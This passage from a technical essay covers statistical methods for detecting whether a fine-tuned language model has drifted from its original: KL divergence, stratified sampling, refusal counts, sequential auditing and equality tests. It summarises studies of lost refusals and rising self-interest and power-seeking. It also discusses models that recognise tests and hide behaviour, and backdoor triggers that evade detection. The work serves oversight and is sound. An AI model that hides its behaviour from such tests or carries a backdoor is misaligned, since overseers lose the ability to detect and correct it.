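A developer can write harmful requests and give them to both models instead of waiting for such requests to appear in unprompted samples. The developer still has to decide how many prompts of each kind to use, and whether to measure the KL divergence on them or count refusals.

### Sampling each kind of context separately

Suppose the developer sorts contexts into harmful requests and ordinary ones, decides how many responses to sample in each group, and estimates the conditional KL of each group separately. This is stratified sampling. The average over all contexts is then

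(1 − e) × estimate for ordinary contexts + e × estimate for harmful requests,

which is unbiased if the contexts within each group come from P.

If a group has weight w and n responses, and its log-ratios have standard deviation σ, it adds w²σ²/n to the variance of this average. One more response reduces that term by about w²σ²/n². If the reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a response to that group would lower the variance, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal in all groups. That happens when n is proportional to wσ, a rule called Neyman allocation.

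With e = 0.001 and 2 nats of background drift in both groups, σ is 2 for ordinary contexts and about 2.2 for harmful requests. Out of 10,000 responses, the best allocation therefore gives harmful requests only 11, one more than random sampling would give them on average. Other allocations have these standard errors, in nats:

| Responses to harmful requests, out of 10,000 | Standard error, all contexts | Standard error, harmful requests |
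|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0200 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.0201 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.0283 | 0.03 |

Using 100 harmful requests instead of 11 makes almost no difference to the overall average but makes the estimate for harmful requests three times as precise. The lost refusals add only 0.0028 nats to the overall average, which is too little to detect under any of these allocations. Among harmful requests, losing the refusals raises the conditional KL from 2 nats to 4.84, an increase of 13 standard errors with 100 responses.

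The developer should therefore first choose the precision needed for harmful requests, and report the conditional KL on those requests separately. Getting a standard error of 0.5 nats takes about 20 responses. Reporting this KL separately also helps because it doesn't depend on e, which is very uncertain.

### Oversampling and reweighting

The developer can also apply importance sampling to the contexts alone, drawing them from a distribution R in which harmful requests are more common and multiplying each log-ratio by P(c)/R(c). The responses need no weight, because P still generates them. If half of the contexts drawn from R are harmful requests, and the mix within each group is unchanged, the weight is 0.002 for every harmful request and 1.998 for every ordinary context.

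If P and Q differ only in their responses to harmful requests, this R needs about 1/900 as many responses as random sampling to reach the same precision. With 2 nats of background drift, it needs three times as many as random sampling, because most of the noise comes from the ordinary contexts and R includes fewer of them. A stratified sample with half of its responses in each group needs only twice as many as random sampling, because it fixes the number in each group.

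Reweighting also requires someone to calculate these ratios. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any method of searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour can be used for importance sampling if the ratios can be calculated. They can't be calculated for prompts that a person wrote by hand, because there is no R(c). The unweighted average is then the conditional KL on those particular prompts, which is usually what the developer wants to know, but it isn't an estimate of any part of KL(P||Q).

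### Counting refusals

The simplest test is to send the harmful requests to Q and count how many it refuses. For the loss in the running example, ten requests are plenty. If the developer flags Q when it refuses five or fewer, the test would wrongly flag a model that refuses 98% of the time about once in a million tests, and would miss a model that refuses 5% of the time about three times in a million. If P's refusal rate is unknown, the developer can send the same ten requests to both models. If P refuses all ten and Q refuses one, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests if the two models had the same refusal rate.

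A smaller loss takes more requests. To compare two refusal rates p and q with 5% false alarms and 80% power, the number of requests for each model is approximately

n = 2.8² × ( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ) / (p − q)².

The formula comes from requiring the difference p − q to equal 2.8 standard errors. For a fall from 98% to 90%, it gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064 ≈ 134. Compliant responses are so rare that the normal approximation is rough, and the usual correction for small counts raises the number to about 160. Detecting the same loss by using unprompted samples to estimate the total divergence would take billions of texts.

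The developer can test P thoroughly once and reuse the result for every modified version. If P's refusal rate is known to be 98%, 55 requests to Q are enough to check for a fall to 90%. The developer flags Q if it complies with four or more of them. The chance of this is 2.4% if the refusal rate is unchanged and 81% if it has fallen to 90%.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent, so ten responses to one request don't count as ten requests. Even if Q refuses all of 100 independent requests, its compliance rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals in a row.

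### What KL adds on the same prompts

KL divergence can reveal a shift that hasn't yet changed the responses a tester reads. Suppose the probability of compliance rises from 2% to 30% and the tester uses greedy decoding. Both models then refuse every time, even though the refuse-or-comply divergence is 0.28 nats. If one token determines whether the model refuses, the exact next-token divergence reveals the shift from a single prompt. Random sampling would also reveal it, but only after a number of responses.

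In that case the developer could also read the probability of refusing directly from the model's token probabilities instead of estimating the divergence. This gives the size and direction of the change without sampling noise. However, it requires access to those probabilities and works less well for models whose refusals begin several tokens into a response or after long reasoning.

A developer can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether a change is harmful, because the divergence is positive whether the behaviour improves or worsens. A fall in refusals from 98% to 90% gives 0.051 nats, and an improvement from 98% to 99.9% gives 0.041. The developer therefore has to read or classify the responses even when the divergence is large. A large divergence on one kind of prompt is most useful for deciding where to collect more responses.

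### A test with a stated precision

A refusal count also needs an error estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) works out the precision of such a test in detail, then checks whether the test can detect harm of a known strength.

The test has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't require. The second has 30 questions about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six paraphrases. The third set is 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, classifies each response as aligned or not. Kaplan calls a fall in the share of aligned responses "drift", so here the word refers to behaviour, not KL divergence.

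Kaplan began with a null test, in which every model answered all the questions twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. It excluded zero in one of 40 for the questions about being stopped or modified, and in none for harmful requests.

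Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness. When the classifier labelled 600 responses a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. In the comparisons Kaplan analysed, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than using a better classifier. Adding paraphrases helps less than adding new questions, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Kaplan resampled whole questions to calculate the confidence intervals, and found that treating every response as independent could understate the variance by a factor of up to three.

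The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would detect with 80% power, which is again 2.8 standard errors. In comparisons where little had changed, it was about 3 to 11 percentage points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. The test with 35 harmful requests would therefore easily detect the fall from 98% to 5% in the running example, but would probably miss a fall to 90%. The minimum also depends on how often the model gives the aligned answer at the start. Qwen3.5-9B gave it on about 95% of the self-interest questions when it reasoned first, so its answers varied little and a change of about 3 points was detectable. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave it only about 63% of the time, and a change had to reach 8 to 11 points to be detectable.

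By the same arithmetic, comparing rates of rare behaviours takes many responses. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model. Published rates are often this low, and one well-known evaluation has only eight questions.

### Known doses of harmful training data

To create drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Each model's score was compared with that of a version trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. These are the changes in aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points:

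| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected by training data that was 75% harmful when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. A second language model's ratings of the responses, on a scale from 1 to 7, showed the same pattern for harmful requests. At 75%, the average rating didn't change with reasoning on but fell by 1.43 with reasoning off.

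A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run on the 75% model, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after up to 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift by less, and that result is less certain. Reasoning may have had this effect because the training answers contained none, so the training mainly changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason first.

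The figure of −1.2 probably makes the model look a little too good, because Kaplan discarded and retried any attempt in which Qwen ran out of tokens before answering. A drift of about 4 points remained in the run that cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. Scores also varied by up to 3 points between servers, and most of the harmful shares had only one training run. None of this comes close to explaining the 29-point gap between the two settings, but the finding rests on a single small reasoning model.

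Conditional KL depends on the reasoning setting in the same way, although Kaplan didn't measure KL divergence. The same question with reasoning on and with reasoning off is two different contexts, and a small divergence in one doesn't guarantee a small divergence in the other. Testing prompts in only one setting leaves out half of the contexts.

When Kaplan detected no change, Kaplan reported how large a change could still be present, using the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The range was ±2.9 points for the 75% model with reasoning on. It was ±9.2 points for the 25% model with reasoning off, so the test did not show that this model was unchanged.

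### Choosing what to compare with

The version trained only on correct answers is a good reference for isolating the effect of the harmful answers, but not for finding out whether a model has lost its refusals, because correct medical advice also weakened them. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained on correct advice refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original. For Llama, the fall was 19 points. Comparisons with these versions miss that part of the loss. Kaplan hadn't planned to test this effect and calls the result exploratory, but it agrees with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. A developer who wants to know whether Q still refuses as often as P should compare Q with P.

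Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations along directions that other researchers had linked to particular traits. The power-seeking measurement rose steadily with the harmful share, even at levels where Qwen's answers with reasoning on didn't change. At a 75% harmful share, both this measurement and the self-interest answers with reasoning off had moved 71% as far as they did at 100%. However, training on correct advice alone had already moved the measurement about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. KL divergence probably has the same weakness, since a harmless fine-tune could produce most of the divergence.

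### Two tests for a changed model

A statistical test starts with a claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the evidence against it is strong enough. Two tests from 2024 have different null hypotheses, so a rejection means something different in each.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares two models by scoring each response from 0 to 1 for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two models' score distributions differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The test is sequential, so the tester can check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

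The evidence takes the form of a bet. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and sends the same prompt to both models. If b is the original model's score and b′ the modified model's, the wealth is multiplied by

( 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) ) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to give higher values to scores that are more typical of the original model. (Here e is the base of the natural logarithm.) If the null hypothesis is true, the wealth can't be expected to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The tester raises the alarm at 20, which keeps false alarms at or below 5% no matter how often anyone checks.

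For example, suppose the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, ε is zero, and the network has learned to give 0.4 to refusals and −0.4 to compliance. Each time P refuses and Q complies, the wealth is multiplied by 1.8. Six such prompts bring it to 34, so detecting the loss in the running example takes six or seven harmful requests once the network has learned. For a fall from 98% to 90%, the best possible bets would bring the wealth to 20 after roughly 100 requests. This is comparable to the fixed test with 134 requests for each model, and the tester can stop early if the loss is larger.

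Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral chat models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each. With a tolerance of zero and prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the test detected almost 80% of the least changed Llama versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

A tolerance of zero is often too strict, because almost any fine-tuning changes the scores a little. In one experiment, the researchers set ε to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. This is reasonable if the prompts are relevant to the behaviour. But if only 1 prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request, the fall in refusals from 98% to 5% changes the overall distribution of scores by at most 0.00093, which is well within the tolerance. The test would correctly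 accept a model that has lost its refusals. If every prompt is a harmful request, the distance can be as large as 0.93. The researchers warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors. It also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour.

Model Equality Testing, the method from Gao and colleagues that compares how many tokens match between texts, has a stricter null hypothesis: the two models have exactly the same distribution of responses to the chosen prompts. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of responses from the original model and compares them. The method doesn't require the tester to define or score a behaviour.

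Gao and colleagues used the test to check 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 produced different text from the weights Meta had published. Testing one service on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. The results depended on the prompts. One company's Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

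If none of the prompts is a harmful request, a model that has lost only its refusals satisfies the null hypothesis exactly, so the test can't detect the loss however many responses the developer samples. Besides narrowing the prompts, the developer can narrow the test to compare a single feature of the responses, such as whether each one passes an automatic check, instead of counting matching tokens. If the feature is whether the model refused, the test compares refusal rates.

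Later tests have used other features, such as sentiment and word variety. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured these and similar properties in fictional reviews and news stories written by models. They tested the null hypothesis that a property has the same distribution in two sets of texts, and they report that these simple properties can distinguish one language model from another. A model that has lost its refusals may still write the same film reviews, though, so this test too would need harmful requests.

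### Behaviours too rare to sample

Some behaviours are so rare that even well-chosen prompts produce no examples. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in transformers with one to four layers by estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, which can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from 10^−20. Their best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that favour the token and then reweights them. Another approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates to the rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined these methods and found that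 the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no suitable input. Their own method, which approaches the rare activations in stages, did best or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad. The older extrapolation did better when underestimates were treated as much worse, because it tends to overestimate. All these experiments concern single tokens in small models. Angell and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying refusals. According to Parulekar and Liu, they steer a model towards harmful responses to a fixed prompt, then reweight those responses to estimate how often the unsteered model would produce one.

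### When nobody knows which contexts matter

The main objection to all these prompted tests is that someone has to know what to test. Refusals are an easy case because developers train them deliberately and can write harmful requests to test them. But a developer may not think to check whether a coding model still asks for confirmation before it deletes files. A known behaviour can also disappear only in settings that nobody tried, such as Qwen with its reasoning turned off.

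The objection is correct, and unprompted samples only partly address it because they contain few examples of any rare context. Their advantage is that P may write about something no tester thought of. A sample of 100,000 user messages has at least a 95% chance of including any given kind of context that makes up 0.003% or more of user messages.

This makes unprompted samples more useful as a source of prompts than as a way to estimate the total divergence. The developer can sample only the user messages from P, which takes much less compute than generating whole conversations. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 messages take 5 million tokens, and with e = 0.001 about 100 of them are harmful requests. The developer can then group the messages by topic, pick the same number from each group, and generate responses only to those. This is stratified sampling again, but the groups come from the samples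 instead of a list.

For example, suppose a developer samples one response to each of 20 messages from each of 1,000 topics. One topic consists entirely of harmful requests, and every topic has 2 nats of background drift. To allow for 1,000 tests, the developer flags a topic when its average log-ratio is at least about 1.8 nats above the background. The lost refusals raise the harmful topic's average by 2.84 nats, so the test flags it about 98% of the time if the averages are roughly normal. If harmful requests make up only a quarter of the topic, they raise its average by only 0.71 nats and the test nearly always misses them. Real topics will also differ in how much harmless drift they have, so the test will flag some topics because of that drift rather than a lost behaviour.

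Once a group looks suspicious, the developer should write new prompts to test it. Kaplan did this with self-interest. In a preliminary run of 47 questions covering seven kinds of behaviour, training on only harmful answers didn't clearly change the overall score. The estimated change was −2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But self-interest fell by about 18 points. On 30 new questions, it fell by 12 points. An estimate is likely to shrink like this when researchers choose a behaviour because it showed a large change, since part of that change was probably luck.

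Detecting a difference on ordinary text can also be a reason to begin such a search, particularly when the model was supposed to stay the same. Prompts very different from those where a change matters can still reveal it. For example, Gao and colleagues used Wikipedia prompts to detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code.

Real conversations are another source of contexts, if the developer has them and is allowed to use them. They include requests that P would hardly ever write, in the proportions that users send them. Kaplan suggests using unpredictable questions from real use because models may recognize a test and behave differently. Two language models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, giving them an average of 6 out of 7. The questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others, but this doesn't rule out that a model is deliberately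 hiding its behaviour.

Some triggers will be missing from all of these sources. A secret phrase that activates a backdoor is unlikely to appear in P's own text, in a tester's list or in ordinary users' messages, and a developer who never sends it will see the two models respond identically.
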